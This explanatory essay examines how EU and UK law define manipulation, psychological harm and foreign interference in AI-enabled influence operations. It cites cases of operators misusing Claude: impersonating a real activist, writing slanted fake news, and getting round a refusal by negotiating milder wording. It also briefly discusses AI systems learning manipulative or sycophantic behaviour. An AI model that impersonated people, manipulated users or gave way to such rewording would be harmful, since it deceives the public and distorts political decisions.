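# How the law defines manipulation and psychological harm in AI-enabled influence operations

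## What the law is trying to define

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to change what a population believes or does, often with its source or purpose hidden. Governments, political parties, exile movements and advertising agencies all run them. Such operations are much older than computers, but in the 2020s the people running them have AI systems to write, translate, illustrate and reply for them, and legislators in several countries have set out to prohibit these AI-enabled operations. To do that, legislators must define manipulation and psychological harm and decide where lawful persuasion ends. The statutes now in force differ on these points.

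Companies that find and remove these operations already use their own definitions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines covert influence operations in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who hide who they are or what they intend. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, uses a wider definition in its threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers efforts to deceive, distort or covertly influence, "typically" while concealing who is behind them. Because "typically" means concealment isn't strictly required, Anthropic's definition may cover a campaign that openly states its sponsor and aims, which OpenAI's would exclude.

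Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, avoids having to define manipulation by removing networks that use false identities to mislead people, whatever those networks post (*H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*, 2026). This approach makes sense because, as *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) points out, inauthentic activity need not involve any falsehood, and one Russian network that Meta removed was promoting genuine Reuters and Politico articles about a Kremlin envoy. But a state that wants to fine or imprison somebody has to meet a stricter test than Meta, which can close an account under its own terms of service.

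### What AI adds

The easiest change to see is that influence operations use generative AI more often. *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025), from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, counted 102 reported cases of generative AI in attempts to influence 41 elections, 27% of those held between 2023 and 2024. The Centre's previous count, for 2021 to 2023, found one case. Because these counts include only reported cases, the increase partly reflects more people looking for them. By August 2026, though, Meta could identify generative AI in every network it described.

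Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X, found that operators were making accounts behave more like people instead of flooding the site with text. AI makes that cheaper too. A synthetic persona is an online identity that an AI system runs and that its operators present as a real person. Meta now finds what it calls "full-stack" personas, which combine photographs and videos of the same invented face with an AI-written biography and research articles.

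AI also lets operators tailor messages to each recipient and continue the conversation when the recipient replies. One operation that Anthropic linked to an Iranian opposition movement in exile sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it that it was now that person, and used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware of this.

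In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect this to lead to thousands of personas that have lasting memories, pursue a common goal in varied voices, test wordings on real users and spread the ones that work. Much of this was projection when they wrote it, but some of it has since happened. According to unnamed US officials cited in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com news report, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) handled every stage of several campaigns in 2026, from opening the fake accounts to coordinating their posts. The officials also called the campaigns crude. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks for Africa, argues that mixed teams of people and machines remain more likely than full automation because an effective operation still needs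 local networks.

### A campaign for hire

A 2025 case shows the kind of conduct a legislator has to describe. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency based in France. The operator registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and paired the sites with 70 matching accounts on X. More than 250 other accounts, many with AI-generated faces, commented on the articles and shared them. The articles carried the bylines of invented reporters. Claude wrote some from scratch and produced others by rewriting real journalists' work, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences.

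The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, aimed mainly at the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. On 11 September 2025, its sites ran almost identical pieces on the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers with a stake in that conflict were paying, but it could not confirm who they were and found no sign that a government was directing the network. Hardly anyone seems to have read the articles. Anthropic rated the operation two on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an operation spreads, because it appeared on several platforms but there was no evidence of an audience beyond the network itself.

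### The parts of a prohibition

Most people would say that LKM did something wrong. To get anyone convicted of it, a prosecutor would have to identify an offence and prove each of its parts, which lawyers call elements.

The conduct element is what the accused did. LKM's operation included several acts that a law could prohibit: inventing journalists, running the commenting accounts, slanting other people's reporting, and selling all of this in secret. The choice affects who else the law would cover. An offence of publishing under a false name would also cover dissidents who write under pseudonyms, and an offence of slanting the news would also cover many newspapers.

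The mental element is what the accused must have intended, known or disregarded. Deliberate deception is easy to infer from an invented byline, but an intention to sway an election is much harder to infer when the agency wrote for opposing sides and may have cared only about the fee. A statute that required only participation would also make criminals of unwitting subordinates. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports on a sham research centre whose Latin American staff apparently did honest research with no idea that they were working for Russians. Where AI agents do the writing, the person in charge may never have seen the message at issue. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a University of Southern California study in which a human sets the goal and picks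 the team, and the agents write the posts and copy whatever succeeds.

Some offences also require a result, as murder requires a death. But a witness who lies on oath commits perjury whether or not the court believes the lie. If a law against manipulation required actual harm, LKM's near-empty websites would probably fall outside it, unless the prosecutor could charge an attempt.

Where the law requires a result, the prosecutor must also prove that the conduct caused it. This is the weakest part of a case against an influence operation. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of its content and could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. The operation also aimed to sow general distrust, which is harder to measure. *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* (Lahmann,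 Custers and Scott, 2025) reviews the wider literature on such campaigns, including the newer work on generative AI, and finds it inconclusive and contested. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. Even a large following is weak evidence of influence. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that about 79,400 accounts followed a set of Iranian-run profiles posing as Americans, but Meta described the engagement as "meaningful but limited", and nobody has shown that a follower changed a vote.

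If drafters require proof that a communication changed minds, the offence will produce few convictions, but without that requirement the law would punish communication that hasn't been proven to hurt anyone.

Exceptions exclude conduct that the other elements would cover unintentionally, such as satire, journalism, academic research and undercover police work. Commerce is harder to deal with. Anthropic removed an account in Kenya whose user had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, all presented as spontaneous opinion. The user applied the same template, word for word, to advertising for shops. A definition broad enough to cover the political tweets would also cover the retail ones, unless the drafter exempts advertising or limits the offence to political aims.

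### Criminal offences and regulatory bans

A legislature can use these elements in two kinds of law. In a criminal case, a public prosecutor brings the case and must prove every element to a very high standard, which English-speaking countries call proof beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction can lead to prison and carries a stigma.

A specialist authority, such as a consumer or data protection agency, usually enforces a regulatory ban. It investigates, orders the conduct to stop and imposes fines, mostly on companies, which can then appeal to a court. In common-law countries the authority commonly has to show only that a breach was more likely than not, and it often need not prove intention. The fines can still be very large. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that breaches the ban on certain manipulative AI systems can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover,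 whichever is higher. Regulatory and criminal law can also overlap. Since its *Engel* judgment of 1976, the European Court of Human Rights has looked at the substance of a penalty as well as its legal classification, and where the penalty is criminal in substance, the accused is entitled to the protections of a criminal trial.

Which kind of law fits depends a good deal on who the operator is. A regulator can fine an advertising agency in France but can do very little to a propaganda office in Iran, though a criminal charge may restrict the travel of the people it names. Investigators often begin without knowing which kind of operator they have found. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that AI is likely to blur the distinction between state-sponsored activity, crime and influence activity more broadly, as reported in Information Age's *AI making foreign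 interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* (2026). The LKM case is an example, because Anthropic could name the agency but not the client.

### Legal certainty

Legal certainty is the rule that a criminal law must be clear enough for people to know in advance what it forbids. In Europe it rests on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights reads the article to require that people be able to foresee, with a lawyer's help if necessary, which acts will make them liable. American courts apply a similar rule under the constitutional guarantee of due process. They strike down a criminal statute as void for vagueness if ordinary people have to guess at its meaning or if it invites arbitrary enforcement, and they apply this test more strictly to statutes that affect speech. Both systems accept some imprecision. Criminal codes use many words such as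 "reasonable" and "dishonest", which courts have made workable case by case.

"Manipulate" is harder to define than those words. In ordinary use it covers fraud, flattery and advertising, and people often use it to condemn an influence as much as to describe one. Musulan and colleagues, drawing on earlier philosophical work, say that persuasion offers people reasons or information, while manipulation often deceives them or shapes their decisions without their awareness. Other accounts differ, but on any of them, whether a message is manipulative depends partly on what happens in the reader's mind. Nobody can observe that directly, and the author of a campaign advertisement cannot check it before publishing.

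Vague words also leave much to the discretion of enforcers, who may have an interest in the outcome. Schroeder and colleagues observe that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of manipulative information. Anthropic describes a Turkish company that sold a platform that ran about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters and spread invented allegations against an opposition politician. The company also presented itself as a counter-disinformation service and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

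Precise definitions also have a drawback, because people who know exactly what is forbidden can stay just within the limits. When Claude identified one of the Malaysian documents as material for political defamation and refused to help, the operator negotiated milder wording and continued towards the same end. Operators will adapt in the same way to a statute that lists forbidden techniques one by one.

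### What the law might protect

The law's choice of words reflects a choice about what to protect, and there are at least three candidates. Lahmann and colleagues cite the scholar Miller's distinction between psychological harm to individuals and harm to institutions. The third candidate falls between these two. It is a person's control over their own mind, which someone can violate without making the person ill or harming any institution.

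Harm to health is the kind most familiar to lawyers. Schroeder and colleagues warn of AI personas that heap tailored abuse on a journalist or politician until the target withdraws from public life. The victim may suffer anxiety or depression that a doctor can diagnose. Legislators still have to decide how severe the harm must be for the law to apply, and existing thresholds range from non-trivial harm to psychiatric illness.

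The case of the cloned activist concerns people's control over their own minds, which a law that protects only health does not cover. The activist's contacts may have suffered no harm to their health, and their opinions may not have changed. But they confided their political views to a clone they took for the activist, and the operators used the conversations to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people.

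A community's collective decision can suffer even when no individual has a complaint. Schroeder and colleagues explain this through the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the pooled guesses of many people can beat an expert's. The effect depends on people judging independently. If one agency runs 250 accounts that appear unrelated, a reader who takes them for 250 separate opinions gives them far too much weight, and so does everyone who then listens to that reader. Each person's share of the harm may be too small to measure, let alone prove in court.

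Five positions have grown up around these choices:

- Ban harmful distortion: prohibit techniques that impair people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.
- Ban covert foreign conduct: prohibit deceptive or hidden action on behalf of a foreign power, without asking what it did to any particular mind.
- Protect the mind itself: treat interference with a person's thinking as a wrong even if no illness follows.
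- Put duties on platforms and developers: leave manipulation undefined, and oblige the companies whose systems carry or generate the messages to find and reduce the risks.
- Punish only specific wrongs: keep persuasion free, however unpleasant, and prosecute recognised offences such as fraud, threats and impersonation.

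## Banning techniques that distort decisions and cause significant harm

The best-known ban of this kind is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act. It prohibits companies and public bodies from supplying or using an AI system that uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques if these aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, and the distortion causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide to the Act by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a system is illegal only if it meets all these conditions.

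The Act defines hardly any of these terms, so lawyers turn to the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, which the European Commission approved in draft in February 2025 and adopted that July. The Guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

One argument for this approach is that an authority can apply the test without taking a political position, because it need not ask which side a message favours or who paid for it. Another is that the ban leaves most influence legal. A shop's chatbot that flatters customers may be using a manipulative technique, but it stays legal because it does them no serious harm. A frank argument that leads somebody into a ruinous investment is also legal, since it uses no forbidden technique. The ban covers influence that people cannot fairly defend themselves against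 and that also hurts them, and it is hard to see what anyone would lose by prohibiting that. The European Commission bases the ban on human dignity, because such systems reduce people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends".

An authority can also enforce such a ban before anyone is harmed, because likely harm is enough and the ban covers the sale of a system as well as its use. If a company offered Europeans a platform like the one that ran a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters, an authority could in principle stop the sale before any customer started a campaign. It would not have to prove that anyone meant to cause harm.

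The ban applies to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, who use them professionally. LKM, the French agency behind the 70 fake news websites, would be a deployer, but a volunteer who runs a few personas from home probably would not. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a summary by a legal scholar at the University of Trento, lists purely personal use among the Act's exclusions, along with systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The security exclusion may exempt some operations that states run themselves.

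### Which techniques count

Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness. The European Commission lists images shown too briefly to notice and speech hidden under other sounds, which EU broadcasting law already prohibits in advertising. It also lists misdirection, where a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another, and altering a user's sense of time. Of these, only misdirection resembles a common tactic in influence operations.

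A technique is manipulative if its design or objective aim is to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, usually by exploiting cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances. It still counts if people know that someone is trying to influence them but cannot control or resist its effect. Examples include background sound that makes users anxious and messages that an AI system tailors to an individual's personal data.

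In the Commission's reading, the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can apply even when nobody intended the manipulation, although the word seems to require a human purpose. An AI system may pick up manipulative behavior from its training data, or learn it because the people who trained the system rated it highly. The ban doesn't apply where the manipulation is incidental and the provider took suitable precautions against harm.

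Deceptive techniques matter most for influence operations. They present false or misleading information, with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. The Commission's example is a chatbot that impersonates a friend or relative with a synthetic voice. LKM's invented reporters and a clone of a real activist would probably both qualify. Ordinary AI errors generally don't if the company has warned users about them and built in safeguards. The Commission doesn't apply this exception to systems intended for or used in sensitive settings, which it says include elections.

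Article 50 of the Act requires deployers to label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. A visible label makes deception less likely, so it helps keep a system outside the ban. But the Commission accepts that a labelled deepfake could still distort people's behaviour, so a label isn't a complete defence.

### Material distortion and its origin in consumer law

Material distortion means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The legislators took this definition almost word for word from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which protects consumers from misleading and aggressive selling. The Directive covers only consumers' "transactional" decisions, such as whether to buy something. The AI Act covers any decision by any person or group, but adds a requirement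 of significant harm.

The formula's origin in consumer law greatly affects what an authority has to prove. Under consumer law, as the European Commission explains, an authority has to show only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that anyone's behaviour changed. The Commission applies the same approach to the AI Act, so a technique need only be capable of distorting behaviour, judging by current science and whatever information exists about the system's effect on people in real life. Taken literally, the formula would require an authority to show what a voter would have done without the campaign. Few cases would meet that test, since even the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect.

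The average consumer is a legal benchmark, meaning someone reasonably well informed, observant and careful, allowing for social, cultural and linguistic factors. An authority doesn't have to show that a practice would have misled a particular percentage of the public. In *Compass Banca*, a 2024 case about an Italian lender, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions.

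Under the AI Act, the authority judges a system by its effect on an average member of the group it affects. This test suits a fake news website that shows everyone the same page, but it works poorly for a message written for one reader. The Commission therefore allows the authority to consider the effect on particular individuals when the influence is highly personalised or falls on a specific vulnerable group. In a case like that of the cloned activist, the authority could examine how the clone affected people who already knew and trusted the real person, rather than how a typical Telegram user would have reacted.

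The technique must substantially reduce the person's ability to decide, so minor influence isn't enough. The Commission sets a high standard for an informed decision, which requires the person to know the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. It treats impersonation as a likely case of distortion if it deceives the victim, because the victim then cannot make an informed judgement about who is speaking.

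The Commission also says that the impairment can affect how people form opinions and beliefs. That would cover much political influence, but it goes further than the article, which refers to behaviour and decisions. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, calls the criterion in a similar passage about subliminal techniques highly subjective and potentially difficult to apply. A campaign that made people more cynical without leading them to do anything in particular might still fall outside the ban.

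### What makes harm significant

The European Commission recognises physical, psychological, and financial or economic harm. It defines psychological harm as adverse effects on a person's mental health and psychological and emotional well-being, a definition that doesn't seem to require a diagnosis. It admits that such harm is difficult to measure, partly because it can build up over a long time before anyone notices. It gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour.

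To decide whether harm is significant, an authority should consider five factors:

- Severity: how serious the effects are, on objective and observable evidence, including the way different harms combine.
- Context and cumulative effects: the situation that already existed, and what repeated actions add up to.
- Scale and intensity: how many people the harm affects, and how strongly.
- Vulnerability: harm that would be less significant for most people may be significant for children, older people or people with disabilities.
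- Duration and reversibility: lasting or irreversible harm usually qualifies, while brief harm may not unless it happens often.

The Commission derived these factors by analogy from other areas of EU law. The two judgments it cites are about nature conservation, one on cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea and the other on a planned road near Galway in Ireland. An ecologist can survey a mudflat before and after fishing, but authorities seldom have a comparable baseline for the mental health of the people a campaign reached.

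The Commission requires the effects on individuals to be material and significant in each case, so an authority probably cannot add up a million slight effects and call the total significant. This limits the use of scale, which looks like the most useful factor against an influence operation because such an operation may do a little harm to a great many people. The threshold also excludes a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. In the Commission's view, the chatbot is legal because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit to health outweighs it.

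LKM's network would probably escape the ban because of the harm requirement. Its bylines were deceptive, and an authority could argue that it aimed to distort readers' judgement. But nobody has identified a reader who suffered, or was likely to suffer, physical, psychological or financial harm from its slanted articles about Congo.

A plausible causal link must connect the harm to the distorted behaviour and to the technique. The Future of Privacy Forum treats this as a separate condition. The standard is lower than a criminal court would require. The authority considers whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what they did to prevent it. If a well-being chatbot pushed its users to exercise without rest or water and one of them had a heart attack, the European Commission would apply the ban even if the provider only wanted to make people healthier. It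 would not hold the provider responsible for a user's depression if the causes lay elsewhere in that person's life and the provider could not have known about them.

### The Commission's test for lawful persuasion

The ban doesn't apply to lawful persuasion, which the European Commission distinguishes from manipulation mainly by its openness. Persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it gives people relevant and accurate information, explains what the AI system is for and how it works, and leaves them able to evaluate what they hear. Manipulation is usually covert, and people might decide differently if they knew about it.

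The Commission also considers who benefits. Software that reads customers' emotions with their knowledge, to give them better support, is persuasion, but it is manipulation if the software does so secretly to offer a higher price when a customer is most likely to buy. Consent can make even subliminal techniques acceptable, as in a language course whose learners know about them and freely agree to their use. Compliance with other laws, such as those on data protection, also counts in a company's favour. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

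The Commission's criteria for persuasion fit commerce better than politics. A campaign advertisement rarely offers the information needed for a balanced choice. It serves the candidate's interests first, and it almost never explains the AI system that helped write it. If every criterion had to be met, much ordinary campaigning wouldn't count as persuasion. That would not make it illegal, because an authority would still have to establish a forbidden technique, material distortion and significant harm. This leaves a large area of influence that doesn't meet the Commission's description of persuasion but isn't prohibited.

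### The separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The system doesn't have to use a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The authority also doesn't have to show that the system appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission says this is because the vulnerability already reduces that ability.

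Article 5(1)(b) covers no other vulnerabilities. A specific social or economic situation can mean extreme poverty or belonging to an ethnic or religious minority, and it may include temporary circumstances such as unemployment, heavy debt or migration status. Loneliness and grievance don't qualify, because anyone may experience them, although exploiting them could still breach Article 5(1)(a). Their exclusion leaves a considerable gap, because influence operations so often work by finding people with a grievance. If someone sorted people in Europe by the traits that the Iranian exile operation used, age would be the only one plainly listed in Article 5(1)(b), and the system would still have to exploit a weakness that comes with age.

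An operator cannot avoid the ban by using a proxy for poverty. The Commission's example is an algorithm that targets low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans. More general data, such as a person's phone model, is too loosely connected to poverty to count.

In one of the Commission's examples, which comes close to an influence operation, a chatbot identifies discontent among its migrant users and pushes them towards extremist views, including violence against other people. Where both bans might apply, the authority should use Article 5(1)(b) if the system targets one of the listed groups, and Article 5(1)(a) if the technique would work regardless of the person's vulnerabilities.

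### Objections and replies

Several critics object first to the Act's wording. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, points out that neither the Act nor earlier EU law defines subliminal techniques. Scholars have proposed definitions ranging from stimuli lasting less than 50 milliseconds to any influence whose workings or effects a person doesn't notice. The narrowest definition would exclude all written propaganda, while the widest might include much advertising. The Guidelines reduce the uncertainty, but a court may disagree with them. The uncertainty matters especially because the fines are so large that a European court might well regard them as criminal in substance, and the principle of legal certainty would then apply in full.

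Others think the ban is too narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the conditions together set a high threshold. The European Commission says that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because violations interfere most with the freedom of others and carry the highest fines. Yet it interprets several of the conditions broadly. For example, it does not require intention, and a technique need only be capable of distorting behaviour. A company unsure whether the ban covers its product cannot easily tell whether an authority will read the conditions narrowly or broadly.

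The Commission responds to criticism that the ban is too narrow by saying that other laws deal with less serious cases. Consumer law does not require significant harm, data protection law requires companies to handle personal data fairly, and the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to use deceptive interface designs. This is a good answer for manipulation by a shop but a weaker one for a political operation, because consumer law applies only when a business is selling something to a consumer.

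A third complaint, that the ban concentrates on hidden stimuli, was fair when applied to the Commission's original proposal, which covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, amendments from the European Parliament led to the ban also covering manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and unintended distortion.

Krook is more concerned about chatbots that hide nothing and cause harm slowly. A Belgian man took his own life after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. Krook doubts that the ban would have applied, because the man was already in despair and his death would be hard to attribute to the chatbot alone. Proof would be difficult, but the wording of the ban is less of an obstacle than Krook suggests. The Guidelines cover people who know about an influence but cannot resist it, allow for harm that accumulates, and require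 only a plausible link. Krook also cites evidence that telling users they are talking to an AI system can deepen their trust in it. If that is right, the Commission relies too heavily on labels.

The ban may also miss output that misleads people without being false. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that a chatbot can distort someone's judgement by agreeing with everything they say or by presenting only some of the opinions on a subject. They think Article 5(1)(a) doesn't cover such output, because they read it as banning only intentional manipulation. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering misleading as well as false information, and as not requiring intention. The Court of Justice has held in a consumer case that accurate information can mislead if a business presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. An authority could use that reasoning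 against an agency that slants genuine reporting. Their objection still holds for harm, because it is hard to identify anyone who has suffered significantly when a chatbot gradually narrows the range of opinions its users encounter.

The ban is least suited to political harm. A voter who changes sides because of a synthetic persona has usually suffered no physical, psychological or financial harm. The Commission mentions wider harm to society, but mainly as something that can accompany harm to individuals. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly argues that profiling voters could have a "significant effect" on them under data protection law without causing significant harm under the AI Act.

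The European Commission's own *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) supports this criticism. Officials reviewed 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, taken from a database of the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development. They found a significant number of political disinformation campaigns, most of which used deepfake videos and images. They concluded that Article 5 may cover some of the systems involved if all its conditions are met, and that labelling rules, the Digital Services Act and the EU's regulation on political advertising deal with part of the problem. The Commission also considered a suggestion to ban AI-generated personas in political messaging, but decided that the practice did not appear serious enough.

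Defenders of the threshold can reply that an authority able to fine people for harming democracy, without identifying anyone they had hurt, would have a dangerous power over its government's opponents. The ban can still apply to political operations that lead to a recognised kind of harm, as when a system incites its users to violence.

It is less certain whether the ban covers harassment. In its review, the European Commission concluded that Article 5(1)(a) doesn't cover AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, because such systems don't manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The same reasoning might exclude a swarm of AI personas that abuses a journalist until the journalist becomes ill, because the abuse causes the illness directly rather than through a distorted decision. If the journalist gave up reporting under the pressure, an authority could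 argue that this was the distorted decision, but it would have to show that significant harm followed from it. The Guidelines mention AI-driven harassment as a source of psychological and physical harm but don't explain how it would satisfy the other conditions.

### The position in late 2026

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. In May 2026 the Commission reported that member states were still designating the responsible authorities and that there was "a lack of practical experience with the prohibitions". No decision under Article 5(1)(a) appears to have been published yet, so no court has tested the Commission's interpretation.

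Anyone who believes a company has broken the ban can complain to a national authority, and authorities can also act without a complaint. Breaches of Article 5 carry the highest fines in the Act. But each member state decides how far these fines apply to its own public bodies, which could matter if a government used AI to manipulate its voters. So far the Commission has examined the risks of generative AI under other laws. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) mentions a formal investigation the Commission opened in January 2026.

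The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU adopted in 2026, seems to have left the two manipulation bans unchanged. It added prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, and these began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Latvian central bank's *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the Commission's Guidelines of February 2025 don't cover the new prohibitions.

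The Omnibus also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The delay affects political manipulation because the high-risk category includes systems intended to influence election outcomes or how people vote. The European Commission said in May that it would clarify whether some disinformation tools belong in that category.

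The planned Digital Fairness Act would update EU consumer law to address practices such as addictive design and manipulative interfaces. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year, after which the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on a text. Because the act is a consumer measure, it would probably do more about manipulative shops and apps than about synthetic personas that aren't selling anything.

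## Banning covert or deceptive conduct for a foreign state

The EU's ban does little about political operations because an authority has to show significant harm to somebody. Other legislatures prohibit foreign interference, meaning wrongful conduct linked to a foreign power and intended to affect another country's politics, rights or institutions. Their definitions depend on who acts and how, rather than on any effect on the victim's mind.

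This makes an offence much easier to prove. Prosecutors can use bank records, messages and account data to show who paid for a campaign, who gave the instructions and which identities were false. They don't have to establish what readers believed before and after. If a foreign government had commissioned LKM's websites, their tiny readership would be no defence.

People also remain free to express any opinion, including a foreign government's. Malcolm Turnbull, then Australia's prime minister, introduced his country's law in 2017 to target influence that is "covert, coercive or corrupt". Jonathan Hall, a barrister who reviewed the UK's state threats legislation until November 2026, quotes this phrase in his 2024 speech *The Foreign Hand and Foreign Interference*. He adds that the Russian embassy could lawfully run an open social media campaign during British local elections.

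Secrecy about the source matters more when the source is a foreign state. A foreign government has no vote, and the voters it tries to influence cannot remove it from office. Voters can allow for its interests when judging its arguments only if they know the arguments come from it. An operator who hides the source prevents them from doing this, even if every statement is true and nobody suffers distress.

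### Prohibited conduct in the British offence

Section 13 of the UK's *National Security Act 2023* makes foreign interference an offence with a maximum sentence of 14 years. The prosecution must prove prohibited conduct, a link to a foreign power, and intention or recklessness about what the Act calls an interference effect. The conduct can take place anywhere in the world. Section 15 recognises three forms of it:

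- A criminal offence: any act that is a crime in the UK, however minor, or would be one if it happened there.
- Coercion: violence, damage to property or reputation, financial loss, threats of any of these, or spiritual pressure.
- Misrepresentation: a false or misleading representation that the person making it knows or intends to be false or misleading.

The spiritual wording covers "causing spiritual injury to, or placing undue spiritual pressure on, a person". It is the closest the Act comes to describing psychological pressure. Hall (2025) writes in *State Threats Legislation in 2024* that the wording comes from election law and could apply to excommunication or a threat to curse somebody's niece. Hall warns against applying it to ordinary religious authority, and thinks that prosecuting a rabbi or imam merely for encouraging a congregation to vote for politicians who support Israel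 or Gaza would be an egregious interference with free expression and religion.

Misrepresentation matters most for influence operations, and the definition expressly includes misrepresenting a person's identity or purpose. Presenting a synthetic persona as a worried British parent would qualify, as would inventing a reporter. Section 15 also covers presenting information misleadingly, "even if some or all of the information is true". Hall's examples include deepfakes, old events presented as recent, and accurate posts from a foreign state that appear to come from ordinary citizens. The Russian network that promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles could therefore have made a misrepresentation without publishing anything false.

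Concealment alone may not meet the Act's test, which requires a representation, though a person can make one by implication or through conduct. Someone who runs an anonymous account and claims nothing about themselves has arguably made no representation, but they do make one if they begin a post "as a nurse in Leeds". The representation must also be one that a reasonable person would consider misleading in a way that is material to the interference effect, so a false profile picture that made no difference to the campaign wouldn't count.

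The person making the representation must know or intend that it is misleading. This knowledge or intent may be hard to prove when an AI system writes falsehoods that no human has read, but the operator would normally know that the persona was fake.

### The link to a foreign power

A foreign power can be a national or regional government, another authority that administers an area abroad, or a governing political party. Hall explains that a person can satisfy the Act's "foreign power condition" by acting for or on behalf of such a power. This includes working under its direction, in collaboration with it, or with money it provided for the purpose. The condition is met only if the person knows about the link, or reasonably ought to, given what else they know.

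A person can also satisfy the condition by intending to benefit a foreign power, even if that power is unaware of them. Parliament wanted to reach volunteers, such as a patriot who intimidates an exiled critic of their home country's leader. It may also be much easier to prove whom a person meant to benefit than who gave the orders, because states use intermediaries to hide their involvement.

The link to a foreign state can run through one or more companies, so a government couldn't protect an advertising agency by paying it through a front company. In Hall's view, digital marketers who run deceptive campaigns and deliberately ignore a state's involvement could commit the offence. The condition applies to friendly governments as well as hostile ones.

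### The intended effect

The Act lists six interference effects. A campaign aimed at voters would most likely interfere with whether or how people take part in an election or another political process. Two other effects are interfering with a person's exercise of a right under the European Convention on Human Rights and affecting how an official carries out public functions. The remaining three are interfering with people's use of public services, interfering with their participation in legal proceedings, and prejudicing the safety or interests of the UK.

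The accused need only intend one of these effects or be reckless about it, whether or not it occurs. In English law, recklessness broadly means knowing of a risk and unreasonably taking it. Someone who deceives nobody personally can also be guilty if they join a campaign intending to cause such an effect, and intend or believe that another participant will engage in prohibited conduct. Hall gives the example of an electrician at a troll farm who knows that it will produce disinformation and wants to help. The researchers in Latin America who unknowingly worked for a Russian front would probably not be guilty, since they told no lies and intended no interference.

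The Act doesn't define "interfering". If an operator uses a synthetic persona to persuade people to vote differently, a jury must decide whether the operator meant to interfere with how those people took part in the election or only to influence it. A prosecutor would presumably argue that the deception turned influence into interference. But the Act lists prohibited conduct and interference effects as separate elements, so a court might want proof of something more than the deception itself.

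The gap is clearer where an operator wants only to spread distrust. Hall concludes that "simply causing people to distrust the authorities is not an interference effect", although it could be a step towards one if, for example, the operator wanted alienated voters to stay at home. The prosecutor would then need convincing evidence of that larger plan. Ministers intended the offence to cover disinformation whose damage can be measured only long after its release, so the wording may be narrower than they hoped.

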